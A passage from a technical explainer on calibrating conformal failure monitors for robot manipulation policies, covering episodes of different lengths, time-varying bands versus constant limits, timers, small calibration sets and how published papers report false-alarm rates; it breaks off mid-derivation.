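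Neither guarantee applies on unfamiliar tasks. The false-alarm target was still met in 40% to 86% of runs with a Learn-then-Test threshold, depending on the target, and in at most 21% of runs with the constant limit. With a more cautious threshold, the scores can change more before false alarms exceed the target, which may explain part of the difference.

Bounding both rates also lets an engineer estimate how far to trust an alarm. If a fraction π of episodes fail, Bayes' rule gives

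P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With β = 60% and α = 10%, an alarm is right at least 86% of the time if half of all episodes fail, but this bound drops to 40% if only one in ten fails. In the experiments of Podolinsky and colleagues, the bound was between 58% and 71%. An engineer who improves the policy should recalculate the bound, because the same monitor's alarms become less trustworthy as failures become rarer.

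An engineer with few labelled failures can still bound missed failures on average by ranking a new failure among the recorded ones, as with successes. A conformal wrapper published in 2026 bounds the probability that a failure occurs without a warning. With the ranking method, nine failed episodes are enough for a 10% bound on average, but 90% confidence in the same bound takes at least 22, all of them detected. If the resulting threshold is lower than the one that keeps false alarms below α, no single threshold can satisfy both bounds without a better score.

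## Episodes of different lengths

The nine episodes in the worked example all last four steps. Real episodes usually end when the robot succeeds, and some successes take much longer than others. In the simulated task of placing a square on a peg, Xu and colleagues recorded successes that took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. When they moved the camera partway through each episode, the average rose to 195 steps and the standard deviation to 60. A time-varying band compares step 180 of a new episode with step 180 of earlier ones, but most of the earlier episodes had ended by then.

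### Why the guarantee survives

For an episode i that lasts T_i steps, the largest scaled deviation is

D_i = the maximum over t = 1, …, T_i of (s_t − μ_t) / m_t.

This is still one number that depends only on its own episode, as long as the engineer fixed μ_t and m_t beforehand for every step up to the time limit. The ranking argument therefore applies whatever the episodes' lengths. Römer and colleagues state their false-alarm bound for a successful episode of any length up to the time limit.

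An episode's length doesn't have to be independent of its scores. A hesitant robot may have both higher scores and a longer episode, but this is harmless because each episode keeps its own scores and length when the episodes are reordered. The monitor also doesn't need to know a new episode's length in advance. It compares each score with the limit for that step and raises no alarm if the episode ends before any score exceeds its limit.

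Discarding calibration episodes that run longer than the band can still invalidate the guarantee. The remaining episodes represent only the faster successes, and nobody can tell at the start of a new episode whether it will be one of them. Raising the time limit after calibration causes a similar problem, because some episodes that would have counted as failures become slow successes, and the calibration set contains none like them.

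### Too few episodes at late steps

A valid band can still be of little use at late steps. If completion times in the peg task follow a normal distribution, about six of the 269 episodes that set the band's mean are still running at step 191, and probably none at step 211. Römer and colleagues warn that an engineer can calculate a time-varying threshold only for steps that enough calibration episodes reach. Like Xu and colleagues, they give a formula for the mean that divides by the full number of episodes at every step up to the time limit. Neither group states how it treated episodes that ended sooner.

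Suppose only one episode in the group that shapes the band lasts beyond step 60. After that step, the mean is that episode's own score, and the spread is zero or undefined. Diquigiovanni and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but dividing by such a small number gives almost any other episode that lasts this long an enormous scaled deviation.

With nine calibration episodes and α = 0.2, q is the second-largest deviation. If only one of the nine reaches step 60, q stays at its usual size, and nearly every new success that lasts this long raises a false alarm. If two of them do, q is enormous, which makes the band far too wide at all the earlier steps, and the monitor hardly ever detects a failure there.

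The guarantee holds in both cases because it applies to all successes together. If a share p of successes are slow, the false-alarm rate among them can be as high as α/p, or 100% if p is smaller than α. With α = 10% and 8% of successes slow, a monitor could flag every slow success and still meet its target, as long as it flagged no more than about 2% of the others. In a slow success, the robot may well have recovered from a mistake, so these alarms can interrupt the recovery.

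### Ways to handle the late steps

| Remedy | What it assumes | Available during the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Pad finished episodes with their last score | A robot still at work scores like one that has just finished | Yes |
| Stop monitoring at the length of the shortest episode | Failures show before the fastest success ends | Yes |
| Run every episode to a fixed time | The policy can safely continue after success | Yes |
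| Hold the band constant at late steps | Late steps resemble the last well-covered step | Yes |
| Index the band by task progress | Progress is measurable, even in a failing episode | Only if the measure uses past steps alone |
| Align the curves in time | Successes go through the same phases at different speeds | Not with methods that need the complete curve |

Only the calibration episodes need padding. It doesn't affect a constant limit on single scores, because repeating the last score can't raise an episode's maximum. With a band, padding can only increase the calibration episodes' deviations, which raises q and makes false alarms rarer. But it can also distort the band's centre. If two thirds of the episodes have finished with a score of 2.4 and the rest are still grasping with a score of 5.0, the padded mean is 3.3, well below the normal score for a robot still grasping. For a running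 total, the engineer should hold the total itself constant, since repeating the last single score would keep adding to it.

Truncation avoids this guesswork by ignoring the late steps. The guarantee holds even if the cut-off is the length of the shortest calibration episode, because a new success that lasts longer than the cut-off is monitored for as many steps as the calibration episodes, and a shorter one has fewer chances to raise an alarm. But truncation can leave much of an episode unmonitored. In the experiments of Römer and colleagues, episodes of a block-sorting task lasted 47 planning steps on average and 75 at most, and those of the chair task lasted 8 on average and 22 at most. The shortest episode can't be longer than the average, so truncating at its length would leave at least 28 steps of the longest sorting episode and 14 steps of the longest chair episode unmonitored.

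If every episode runs to a fixed time, all the curves are complete. *SAFE* does this on a real robot with 13 tasks, allowing 200 steps for pressing a button and 500 for unfolding a cloth, even if the robot succeeds earlier. In two successful examples, the failure score stopped rising once the task was complete. This isn't guaranteed, since a policy that has seen few examples of what to do after success might wander or undo its work. The engineer then has to decide whether the episode still counts as a success. Continuing after success also takes up robot time.

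Holding the band constant is probably the most practical of these remedies. The engineer picks a step that enough episodes in the first group reach, say half of them, and uses the band's centre and width at that step for all later steps. In the nine-episode example, the band's upper edge would stay at 3.8 after the fourth step. A slow episode whose score stayed at 2.0 would never cross it, but one with a delayed grasp that scored 5.0 at step 5 would cross it.

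Slow successes can also have a separate limit. Successes that reach a given step are exchangeable for the same reason that successes are exchangeable after failures are removed. The engineer can therefore rank a slow success's largest deviation after that step among those of the slow calibration successes. If the late limit uses level α₂ and the earlier steps use α₁, at most a fraction α₂ of slow successes raise a late false alarm, and the overall rate is at most α₁ + α₂. A late limit at 10% requires nine slow calibration successes. If 8% of successes are slow, collecting nine takes about 110 calibration episodes.

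### Matching stages instead of steps

Sometimes the problem is a shift in timing rather than a lack of data. Römer and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt, so everything afterwards happens later than expected. Suppose a successful episode in the nine-episode example has scores of 1.0, 2.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 2.0 because the robot grasps twice. Both grasps look normal, but the second raises a false alarm because it comes at step 4, where the band's limit is only 3.8. A constant limit of 8.0 raises no alarm because every score is below it. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold for tasks with such shifts, which Lee and Har also chose.

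Indexing the band by task progress would apply the limit for a grasp, 8.6, to both attempts. The monitor has to estimate progress from the steps so far, for instance using gripper sensors or a network trained to recognise stages of the task, because it cannot calculate the share of the episode that has passed without knowing the final length. If the engineer fixes the rule for estimating progress before calibration, each episode still gives one largest deviation, and the guarantee holds even if the rule often misjudges the stage. However, a robot stuck trying to grasp would keep the generous limit for grasping until time ran out.

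Statisticians call differences between curves in the timing of their features "phase variation" and differences in the height of those features "amplitude variation". In *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data*, Wang, Kurtek and Zhang stretch and compress each curve's time axis until its peaks and valleys line up with those of a template. In simulations with two-peaked curves, conformal intervals computed without this alignment still had the required coverage but were much longer when the timing of the peaks varied.

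The template, like a band's shape, has to come from curves that are not used for calibration. Wang and colleagues average one group of curves to get the template and calibrate on another.

Wang and colleagues designed their method to predict the rest of a partly observed curve, such as a day's traffic flow, and it doesn't directly provide an alarm. Alignment matches the start and end of a curve to the start and end of the template, so it needs the whole curve. A robot monitor would therefore have no aligned score to compare with a limit until the episode was over. For a curve still in progress, Wang and colleagues predict the aligned values from the unaligned part seen so far. They also assume that the time at which observation stops is independent of the curve, which is false if observation stops because the robot has succeeded. Their intervals for the aligned values are pointwise, with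 no guarantee for a whole curve.

An engineer could instead align only the steps so far, repeat this at every step, and do the same for each calibration episode. Each episode would again yield one number, its largest deviation, so the episode-level guarantee would hold. But a flexible alignment can compress a long pause into a short one and make a stuck robot look normal. Both this method and indexing by progress need a separate check on how long the episode is taking.

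### When the score is a clock

Differences in length can also make a failure detector look better than it is. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to the time limit, so failures always last longer than successes. As *SAFE* points out, a score equal to the elapsed time, s_t = t, would separate failures from successes perfectly without using any information about the robot.

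*SAFE* removes this advantage in its main comparison of scores, which measures how often a failed episode has a higher maximum score than a successful one. For each task, it takes the maximum over only as many steps as the shortest episode lasted, so successes and failures contribute the same number of steps. The first version of the paper describes this truncation only for that comparison and doesn't say whether the experiments with time-varying bands also used it. The omission matters only for LIBERO, because episodes in the paper's other tests all run for a fixed time.

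Whether elapsed time alone could have helped detect failures in those band experiments depends on how the band treats late steps. If the centre is the average over episodes still running, elapsed time always equals the centre and never raises an alarm. If the band stays constant after the last step that enough episodes reach, elapsed time soon crosses it. Padding has a similar effect, because elapsed time stops increasing for finished episodes but keeps increasing for the new one. One of the two scores in *SAFE* adds up network outputs between 0 and 1, so it could partly track elapsed time. Reporting results both with and without truncation would show how much of a detector's accuracy comes from episode length.

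### Running totals in slow episodes

Any running total of positive scores grows as an episode gets longer. In the nine-episode example, the limit on the total is 13.7, and episode A finishes with 10.0 after four steps. Suppose a new episode has the same four scores but continues at an ordinary 2.0 per step. Its total is 12.0 at step 5 and 14.0 at step 6, where it crosses the limit although none of its scores was unusual.

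This is consistent with the guarantee. None of the nine calibration episodes lasted longer than four steps, and if all ten successes are exchangeable, the probability that only the new one does is at most 1 in 10. If slow successes were common, some would appear in the calibration set and raise the limit, which would then be too high to catch many failures of ordinary length.

The effect grows as episode lengths vary more. If every step had the same score, the longest sorting episode in the experiments of Römer and colleagues would have 1.6 times the total of an average one, and the longest chair episode 2.8 times. This fits their finding that accumulation helps mainly when failures last longer than successes. Failures can also be short, as in the sorting task, which ends as soon as a block falls off the table and misses its box, so the running total has little time to grow.

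A running total can also be slower than a plain timer. On the peg task, Xu and colleagues tested the accumulated STAC score with its constant limit. Its average detection time was 352 steps, more than twice the average length of a successful episode. A timer that raised the alarm in any episode still running at step 211, three standard deviations above the average success length, would have done so about 140 steps sooner than that average detection time.

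### A conformal limit on time

An engineer can use an alarm for running late, as long as they call it that and calibrate it. Elapsed time can serve as the score. Its maximum over an episode is the episode's length, so the limit is the conformal quantile of the lengths of successful episodes. With 19 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when a new episode outlasts the longest of the 19. Ties in length are common but harmless.

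In the nine-episode example, the time limit is four steps. It flags the slow episode at step 5, one step before the running total does, and the operator knows the alarm is for lateness, not strange behaviour.

Such a limit can catch failures that are hard to recognise from behaviour. People who labelled the failed episodes for *SAFE* found some in which the robot was probably on the right track but ran out of time, and others in which it kept missing the same grasp until the episode ended. A score based on behaviour may stay low throughout the first kind of failure, but a timer gives a warning as soon as the episode has lasted longer than nearly all successes.

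A timer also works well with a band, and the overall false-alarm rate is again at most the sum of their levels. The episodes that shape the band can also calibrate the timer, so the timer needs no extra episodes. The band then only has to extend to the time limit, because any episode that lasts longer has already raised an alarm. Few of the episodes that shape the band last until just before the limit, so it still makes sense to hold the band constant there.

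Like any conformal limit, a timer depends on exchangeability. If completion times in the peg task are normally distributed, a limit of 184 steps flags 5% of successes under ordinary conditions but about 57% after the camera moves. In another simulated task from Xu and colleagues, moving a can between bins, successes took 116 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 14, whether or not the camera moved, so a timer set by the same rule would have kept roughly its intended false-alarm rate.

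## What a cautious band costs in missed and late detections

A monitor can keep its false-alarm guarantee and still miss most failures, or detect them too late to help. Sometimes its false-alarm rate is lower than the engineer asked for, and a less conservative calibration would lower the limit and catch more failures without breaking the guarantee. In other cases the rate is on target, but the limit is high at the steps where failures show up. Lowering it everywhere would cause too many false alarms, so the engineer has to change the limit's shape over time or find a better score.

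The two problems look alike on a plot, but a test on new successful episodes can tell them apart. Suppose α is 10%. If only 2% of several hundred new successes raise an alarm, the limit is too high overall. If about 10% do, the limit can't be lowered overall without pushing the false-alarm rate above α, and any failures it misses are due to its shape or to the score.

### Where the caution comes from

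Bonferroni limits usually give a false-alarm rate below the target. A constant limit meets the target rate but doesn't adjust to how scores change over an episode.

Two-sided calibration lowers the false-alarm rate by assigning part of the allowed error to harmless low scores, but the higher alarm limit misses more failures. Suppose a monitor checks its score only once, successful scores are normally distributed, and failing scores have the same spread but average two standard deviations higher. A one-sided limit at α = 5% is 1.64 standard deviations above the successful mean and catches 64% of failures. The upper edge of a two-sided band at the same α is at 1.96, which reduces false alarms from 5% to 2.5% of successes but catches only 52% of failures.

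A small calibration set lowers the detection rate even when the false-alarm rate is exactly right. With 19 episodes and α = 5%, the limit is the highest of the 19 values. This limit varies a lot between calibration sets, and a low limit adds more false alarms than an equally high one removes. To keep the average false-alarm rate at 5%, the average limit therefore has to be 1.84 standard deviations instead of 1.64, which reduces the share of failures caught from 64% to 56%. *CheckVLA* (2026), which presents a monitor for mobile robots on long tasks, shows a similar pattern. As its calibration set grew, detection improved and then levelled off, while the false-alarm rate stayed near its 5% target.

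Unusual successes affect the limit most when there are few calibration episodes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), on monitoring fine-tuned vision-language-action models, calibrated a constant conformal limit on 20 successful episodes at α = 5%, so the limit is the highest score reached in any of them. The paper notes that one outlier can raise the limit a great deal, and attributes the low detection rates of some methods on some tasks to such outliers.

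If 3% of successes include a clumsy recovery with a huge score, about 46% of calibration sets of 20 episodes contain at least one, and the resulting limit is too high to catch ordinary failures. With 99 episodes, the limit is the fifth-highest maximum, so it takes at least five such recoveries to raise it that far, and 18% of sets have that many. A functional band has the same weakness, since an episode that deviates widely at step 30 can widen the band at step 5.

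Deleting the outlier breaks the guarantee. With 20 episodes, dropping the highest maximum and using the next one doubles the expected false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

### Three thresholds on the same failures

Römer and colleagues' comparison of thresholds shows how large these effects are on robot policies. The table gives averages over five tasks and ten false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. It reports detection time as a fraction of the longest allowed episode, and only for failures that the monitor caught.

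| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes unflagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are too high | Functional band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are too high | Constant limit | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Both scores are too high | Pointwise | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Either score is too high | Functional band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either score is too high | Constant limit | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
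| Either score is too high | Pointwise | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

When both scores had to agree, the functional band caught 13 percentage points more failures than the constant limit and flagged only 3 points more successes. This is good evidence for letting the limit follow the usual course of the scores. The constant limit had a slightly faster average detection time, but that average excludes the 41% of failures it never caught.

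The pointwise threshold's detection rate and false-alarm rate were both 19 percentage points higher than the band's, so its balanced accuracy was the same, 78%. Whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms depends on how often the robot fails. Each extra detection comes with one extra false alarm if half of all episodes fail, and with nine if one in ten fails.

The pointwise threshold also raised its alarms earlier. In the rope-folding task, which allows 70 planning steps, the average difference of 0.17 would amount to about 12 steps. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better for detecting failures than for predicting them. They suggest that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery or shared assembly work, but not in a warehouse where a person has to check each alarm and a misplaced object does little harm.

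However, any lower limit would catch more failures, sooner. The comparison stops at a target false-alarm rate of 10%, while the pointwise threshold flagged 35% of successes. A fairer test would have raised the band's α until it also flagged 35%. If the band had then detected failures equally early, the engineer would have lost nothing by using it and kept an episode-level guarantee, though at a high false-alarm rate.

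The band also had some avoidable disadvantages. Römer and colleagues calibrate it on absolute deviations and then discard the lower edge, which makes it higher than necessary. They also have to use some of the calibration episodes to set its centre. Because of these disadvantages, the altered test conditions and the two definitions of the pointwise threshold, the table shows the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its exact size.

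### Giving STAC a band

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold more directly by keeping the STAC score and replacing its constant limit with a functional band. They used four simulated tasks, with and without a camera shift during the episode. Two of the tasks are Transport, in which the robot has to pass a hammer from one arm to the other, and Toolhang, in which it has to assemble a frame. Times are in steps.

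| Task | Average success ends | Detection, constant | Detection, band | Weighted accuracy, constant | Weighted accuracy, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Square, camera moved | 195 | 373 | 118 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Transport | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Transport, camera moved | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
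| Toolhang, camera moved | 505 | 675 | 304 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Can | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Can, camera moved | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The band did better than the constant limit on all eight detection times and five of the eight accuracies. The average alarm from the constant limit always came after the average successful episode ended, while the band's came before that point on every task except Can.

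The constant limit was slow because STAC adds up its scores. In the nine-episode example, no calibration episode has a total above 4.0 after two steps. A new episode with a total of 7.0 at that point is clearly abnormal, but a constant limit triggers no alarm until the total passes 13.7. A band around the usual total would flag the episode at once.

To calculate accuracy, Xu and colleagues weight the detection rate by the share of episodes that succeed, and the share of successes left unflagged by the share of episodes that fail. This gives the rarer outcome more weight, although they describe the result as reflecting the true balance of successes and failures. On Square, where about 90% of episodes succeed, accuracy therefore mostly measures detection. The accuracy figures imply that the band raised the detection rate there from somewhere between 31% and 43% to somewhere between 73% and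 85%. On Can with the moved camera, the band caught less than 7% of failures, compared with at least 11% for the constant limit.

The constant limit's advantage on Can may come partly from failed episodes lasting longer, which inflates a running total. The printed formula for detection time averages over all test episodes, including those with false alarms. If the program used this formula, early false alarms made the band seem to detect failures sooner than it did.

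Xu and colleagues also calibrated the band on at least 97 successful episodes per task, even for the policy with the fewest recordings. With only 20, the gain could be much smaller.

### Late compared with what?

Average detection time doesn't show whether alarms came in time, because failures begin at different steps. An alarm at step 20 is early if the robot drops the object at step 60, but late if the robot missed the grasp at step 5. An alarm long before anything goes wrong may be a false alarm in an episode that later happens to fail, yet the usual measures count it as a fast, correct detection.

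Measuring how late an alarm is requires a label for when each failure starts. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) examined 500 simulated episodes for each of three policies frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. It then varied α from 2% to 90% and compared the alarms from functional bands with these labels. At the α with the highest accuracy per step, its detector raised its alarm slightly before the average failure began. *SAFE*'s detector was too early in one example and too late in another. But choosing α this way requires labelled failures, and a band with a large α guarantees very little.

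Ma and colleagues also marked episodes in which the robot made a mistake, recovered and succeeded. An alarm during the mistake is correct about the mistake, but the episode-level rate counts it as false because the episode succeeded. If the operator wants the robot left alone to recover, these episodes belong in the calibration set, where they raise the limit. An operator who wants to know about every mistake could define success as an episode without one and calibrate on those episodes alone, but the guarantee would then cover only those episodes.

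In *CheckVLA*, annotators marked the last moment at which the robot could still have recovered, without knowing the detector's output. The monitor gave timely warnings for 70% of 186 natural failures, with an average useful lead of 10.6 steps. In 47 of those failures, there was never a time when a warning could have led to useful action, so a lower threshold would not have helped. Excluding these failures raises the timely share to 78%.

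### Requiring two alarms, or accepting either

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their limits at the same step. Every such alarm is also an alarm on each score alone, so the rule's false-alarm rate over a whole episode stays within the bound for either score. The proof by Römer and colleagues compares the probabilities one step at a time, which isn't enough to bound the rate for the whole episode.

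Under this rule, the false-alarm rate can be far below α. If each score flags 10% of successes and the two are independent, at most 1% of successes exceed both limits, and fewer still do so at the same step. The engineer can recover the unused error by calibrating the pair jointly. Let a_t and b_t be the scaled deviations of the two scores at step t, and summarise each episode by

D = the maximum over all steps t of min(a_t, b_t).

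Both deviations exceed q at the same step exactly when D > q, so setting q to the conformal quantile of D keeps the combined alarm's false-alarm rate at or below α, and close to α unless there are few calibration episodes. In the independent case with α = 10%, each score alone could then exceed its limit in at least 32% of successes, so both limits would be much lower.

Accepting an alarm from either score can double the false-alarm rate to 2α, as with the surgical robot's two cameras. Giving each score α/2 restores the bound, but at α = 5% this takes 39 calibration episodes instead of 19. Joint calibration needs only 19 and uses the larger of a_t and b_t instead of the smaller, as in the bands for several scores described earlier. Whether joint calibration uses the larger or the smaller, the engineer has to fix the scaling beforehand or compute it from other episodes.

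In FIPER's tests, only a small part of the false alarms can be explained by accepting either of two alarms, which can double the false-alarm rate. The target rates average 5.5%, so accepting either alarm should flag at most 11% of successes in familiar conditions. The functional band flagged 82% and the constant limit 57%. Altered conditions probably account for much of the excess. The novelty score, which was trained and calibrated on the same episodes, may also account for much of it. On its own, with a constant limit and no window, that score flagged 55% of successes.

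Römer and colleagues suggest accepting an alarm from either score where a failure could hurt someone or damage expensive equipment, and recommend using the constant limit. This combination caught 93% of failures, compared with 91% when both scores had to exceed the pointwise threshold. Its alarms came earlier by a tenth of the maximum episode length, but it flagged 22 percentage points more of the successful episodes. For an operator who can accept later alarms, requiring both scores and lowering their limits looks like the better choice on these tasks.

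### Tightening the band with the data at hand

One-sided calibration, which *Foresight* uses, needs no extra data, so it should come first.

Setting one limit for each phase of the task takes less data than setting a separate width for every step. *ReAP* points out that normal risk can differ between free movement, contact, grasping and placement, and it includes fixed stages among the time scales for its thresholds. Suppose an engineer knows from earlier demonstrations that grasping scores are usually about 2.5 times as high as the others. In the nine-episode example, they can divide the score at the third step, the grasp, by 2.5 and calibrate on the maximum as usual. All nine episodes still count towards the quantile, which is 3.6. The limit is then 9.0 for the grasp and 3.6 elsewhere, which is low enough to catch the failed episode that ended on 6.0. The engineer needs to know only one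 ratio in advance, and the guarantee would still hold if that ratio were wrong, although the alarm would miss more failures.

Dropping extreme curves before measuring the spread takes more episodes. At α = 5%, the engineer needs at least 58 successful episodes, 39 to shape the band and 19 to set its width.

According to *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, this step makes the width represent the bulk of the data instead of the outliers. That is true of the band's shape, but outliers in the second group must still count towards the quantile for the guarantee to hold. If 8% of successes contain a clumsy recovery and α is 5%, a valid band must let some of those recoveries pass without an alarm. More calibration data won't change that, so the engineer has to accept a larger α or find a score that separates a recovery from a failure.

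## False-alarm rates measured on robots

The stated false-alarm rate of a conformal limit depends on an assumption about future episodes. An engineer can check the rate by running the monitor on new successful episodes and counting how many trigger an alarm. Few robotics papers report that count, although many contain enough information to estimate or bound it.

### Simulated tests with up to 2,000 episodes

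Xu and colleagues ran the largest tests, on four simulated tasks at a nominal level of 5%. For their flow-matching policies, they used several hundred successful episodes to set the width of each band. They ran 1,000 test episodes per task in ordinary conditions, of which 770 to 980 succeeded, and another 2,000 in which the camera moved partway through. Diffusion policies take longer to generate actions, so for these they used only 70 to 90 episodes to set the width, and tested on 125 episodes in ordinary conditions and 250 in which the camera moved.

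The flow-matching tests are large enough to check the nominal 5% false-alarm rate closely. For the frame-assembly task, 523 episodes set the band's width and 770 test episodes succeeded. Allowing for chance in both groups, a valid band should give a measured rate within about 2.4 percentage points of 5% in 95% of such experiments. The diffusion tests are much less precise, so a measured rate of 8% would not be unusual even with a valid band.

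Xu and colleagues show the share of successes left unflagged in a bar chart without printing the values, so there is no exact figure to compare with the nominal 5%. They conclude that bands from ordinary conditions also work well after the camera moves, but this conclusion concerns how well the bands separate failures from successes, not the false-alarm rate alone.

### Bands for changed conditions

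The real-robot experiments had far fewer episodes. For each policy in the crumpled-towel and green-towel tests described earlier, they compared a band calibrated in ordinary conditions with one calibrated in the altered conditions, again at a nominal level of 5%.

| Task and policy | Calibration conditions | Episodes setting the width | Lowest usable α | Test episodes | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
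| Towel, flow matching | Ordinary | 23 | 4.2% | 50 | 29 |
| Towel, flow matching | Altered | 13 | 7.1% | 20 | 12 |
| Spill, flow matching | Ordinary | 18 | 5.3% | 50 | 38 |
| Spill, flow matching | Altered | 14 | 6.7% | 20 | 18 |
| Spill, diffusion | Ordinary | 12 | 7.7% | 50 | 26 |
| Spill, diffusion | Altered | 14 | 6.7% | 20 | 9 |

Some scores flagged nearly every success with the bands from ordinary conditions, and chance can't explain this, even in tests this small. In the towel task, for example, if the limit were the largest of the 23 calibration deviations, more than half of the 29 test successes could exceed it only when the 15 largest deviations among all 52 episodes came from test episodes. If the episodes were exchangeable, the probability of this would be about 1 in 58,000.

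Most scores performed better with bands calibrated in the altered conditions, because successes there score higher and raise the limit. But each of those bands was calibrated on fewer than the 19 episodes that a 5% level requires, and the tests are too small to show the actual false-alarm rates. The comparison is also uneven, because one kind of band was tested on 50 episodes and the other on 20. Judging by the numbers, both tests for the towel task probably drew on the same 50 attempts. Of the 29 successes, 17 were used to build the condition-specific band, leaving 12 to test it.

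A condition-specific band is practical only if the robot can succeed often enough in the new conditions to provide calibration data and someone knows which conditions apply. An engineer who can't tell in advance might pool ordinary and altered episodes in one calibration set. The limit then controls only the average false-alarm rate over that mixture, so the rate in altered conditions can be far higher.

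Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the poor-quality successes should perhaps count as failures. That definition may be sensible for an operator who wants clean execution, but it has to be set before the test. If people can relabel a success as a failure after seeing its alarm, no result could contradict the nominal false-alarm rate.

### What 20 successes can reveal

A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of raising no false alarms on 20 new successful episodes. That chance is 12% if the true rate is 10%, and 4% if it is 15%. A test with no false alarms therefore rules out rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't confirm a rate of 5%.

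One or two false alarms in 20 successful episodes are consistent with a nominal rate of 5%. If the true rate is 5%, two or more of the 20 episodes trigger an alarm in 26% of tests, and three or more do in 8%.

This calculation treats the true rate as known, but a small calibration set makes it uncertain. With 19 calibration episodes and α = 5%, the limit is the highest of the 19 values. No test episode exceeds it exactly when the highest of all 39 values belongs to a calibration episode, which has probability 19/39, or 49%. At least four of the 20 test successes exceed it if the four highest values all belong to test episodes:

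(20/39) × (19/38) × (18/37) × (17/36) = 5.9%.

If the false-alarm rate were fixed at 5%, four or more false alarms would occur in only 1.6% of tests. But a valid band can raise no false alarms in half of such experiments and flag a fifth or more of the successes in one experiment out of 17.

For larger numbers, the standard deviation of the measured rate is roughly

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)),

where n is the number of episodes that set the quantile and m is the number of successes in the test. A huge test can't make up for a small calibration set. With n = 23 and α = 5%, the standard deviation stays above 4 percentage points however many episodes the engineer adds to the test.

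### Testing on new tasks

*SAFE* tests its bands under a harder shift than a change of camera or towel, calibrating them on successful episodes from one set of tasks and testing them on successful episodes from others. Its detectors are small networks that take the internal activations of a vision-language-action model as input. The test covers several such models on LIBERO, on SimplerEnv (a simulator that closely reproduces real robot set-ups) and on a real Franka arm. The paper varies α and plots the share of successful episodes left unflagged against 1 − α. The episode counts below are approximate where they depend on average success rates.

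| Policy and setting | Successes for calibration | Successes on new tasks | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 75 | 80 | Close to α |
| π₀ (a reimplementation), SimplerEnv | 55–70 per robot | 40–88 per robot | Close to α |
| π₀, LIBERO | 120 | 130 | Above α |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 85 | 90 | Above α |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | Part of 300 | 90 | Above α |

None of the competing scores kept the false-alarm rate close to α in all five settings. *SAFE* attributes the excess alarms to differences between the calibration scores and those on new tasks. This is the natural explanation, since successes on three new tasks needn't be exchangeable with successes on seven old ones. The experiment therefore tests whether scores carry over between tasks. To test the calculation of the band itself, one would hold back some successes from the old tasks and count the alarms on those.

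The two good results don't establish exchangeability either. The curves come from a single random choice of new tasks, three on LIBERO and one for each SimplerEnv robot, and another choice could move them considerably. All the points on one curve also reuse the same episodes, so a curve that stays below the line throughout counts as only one piece of evidence.

Part of the excess may instead come from how *SAFE* chose its detectors' settings, such as the learning rate and the way of combining activations. *SAFE* compared settings by their performance on the same held-out episodes that it then used to calibrate the band. This favours settings that happen to give the successful episodes in that set low scores, which makes the limit slightly too low for new successes.

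With π₀-FAST on LIBERO and α = 15%, one of the two detectors flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. By then the policy has seen little more than the instruction and the opening scene, so the detector has probably learned to recognise difficult tasks. Tasks vary widely in difficulty. In *Foresight*'s recordings of the same kind of policy on LIBERO, the policy completed one task in all 50 attempts and another in one of 50. This may explain what goes wrong on new tasks, since even smooth, successful attempts may trigger alarms if the task looks difficult to the detector.

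To get a guarantee for new tasks, an engineer can treat the task as the unit of calibration. The engineer picks one successful episode at random from each calibration task and ranks a successful episode from the new task among them. If the tasks are exchangeable, the usual bound holds. But a 5% level requires at least 19 calibration tasks, none of them used to train the detector, and *SAFE* had 13 real-robot tasks in total.

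### Scores that can't test the limit

One of the two accuracy measures *Foresight* reports is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher maximum score than a randomly chosen success. This measure doesn't use a threshold, so it can't show whether the alarm threshold is well placed. Lee and Har's tests showed that a score can rank episodes well even when its threshold is in the wrong place.

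The other is balanced accuracy, which does give an upper bound. Since at most 100% of failures can be detected,

false-alarm rate ≤ 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

The best *Foresight* detector had a balanced accuracy of 94% on LIBERO at α = 2%, so it flagged at most 12% of successes. On ManiSkill-Long, a set of four longer simulated tasks, balanced accuracy was 80% at α = 2%, so the upper bound is 40%. On household tasks that average more than 8,000 steps, it was 78% at α = 20%, so the bound is 44%. All three bounds are above α, so they don't show whether the detector kept its false-alarm rate within the nominal level.

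The nominal levels also mean little here. For each method and benchmark, *Foresight* tried 15 values of α from 2% to 90% and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy. Each calibration set contained only the successes from a twelfth of the recorded episodes, about 25 on LIBERO and ten on ManiSkill-Long, whereas α = 2% requires at least 49.

Ma and colleagues likewise calibrate on successes from familiar LIBERO tasks, but they design their detector to be accurate on individual steps, and step accuracy doesn't show how many whole episodes trigger an alarm. Their recordings include 407 successes by π₀, 307 by π₀-FAST and 269 by OpenVLA. Even after setting some aside for training and calibration, an engineer could use the rest to measure the false-alarm rate per episode fairly precisely.

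### Recovering the rate from two accuracies

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* doesn't print false-alarm rates either, but it reports a second measure that makes it possible to work them out. Its weighted accuracy is simply the share of all episodes classified correctly (the measure of the same name in Xu and colleagues weights the two outcomes the other way round). If b is the balanced accuracy, w the weighted accuracy and p the share of episodes that succeed, then

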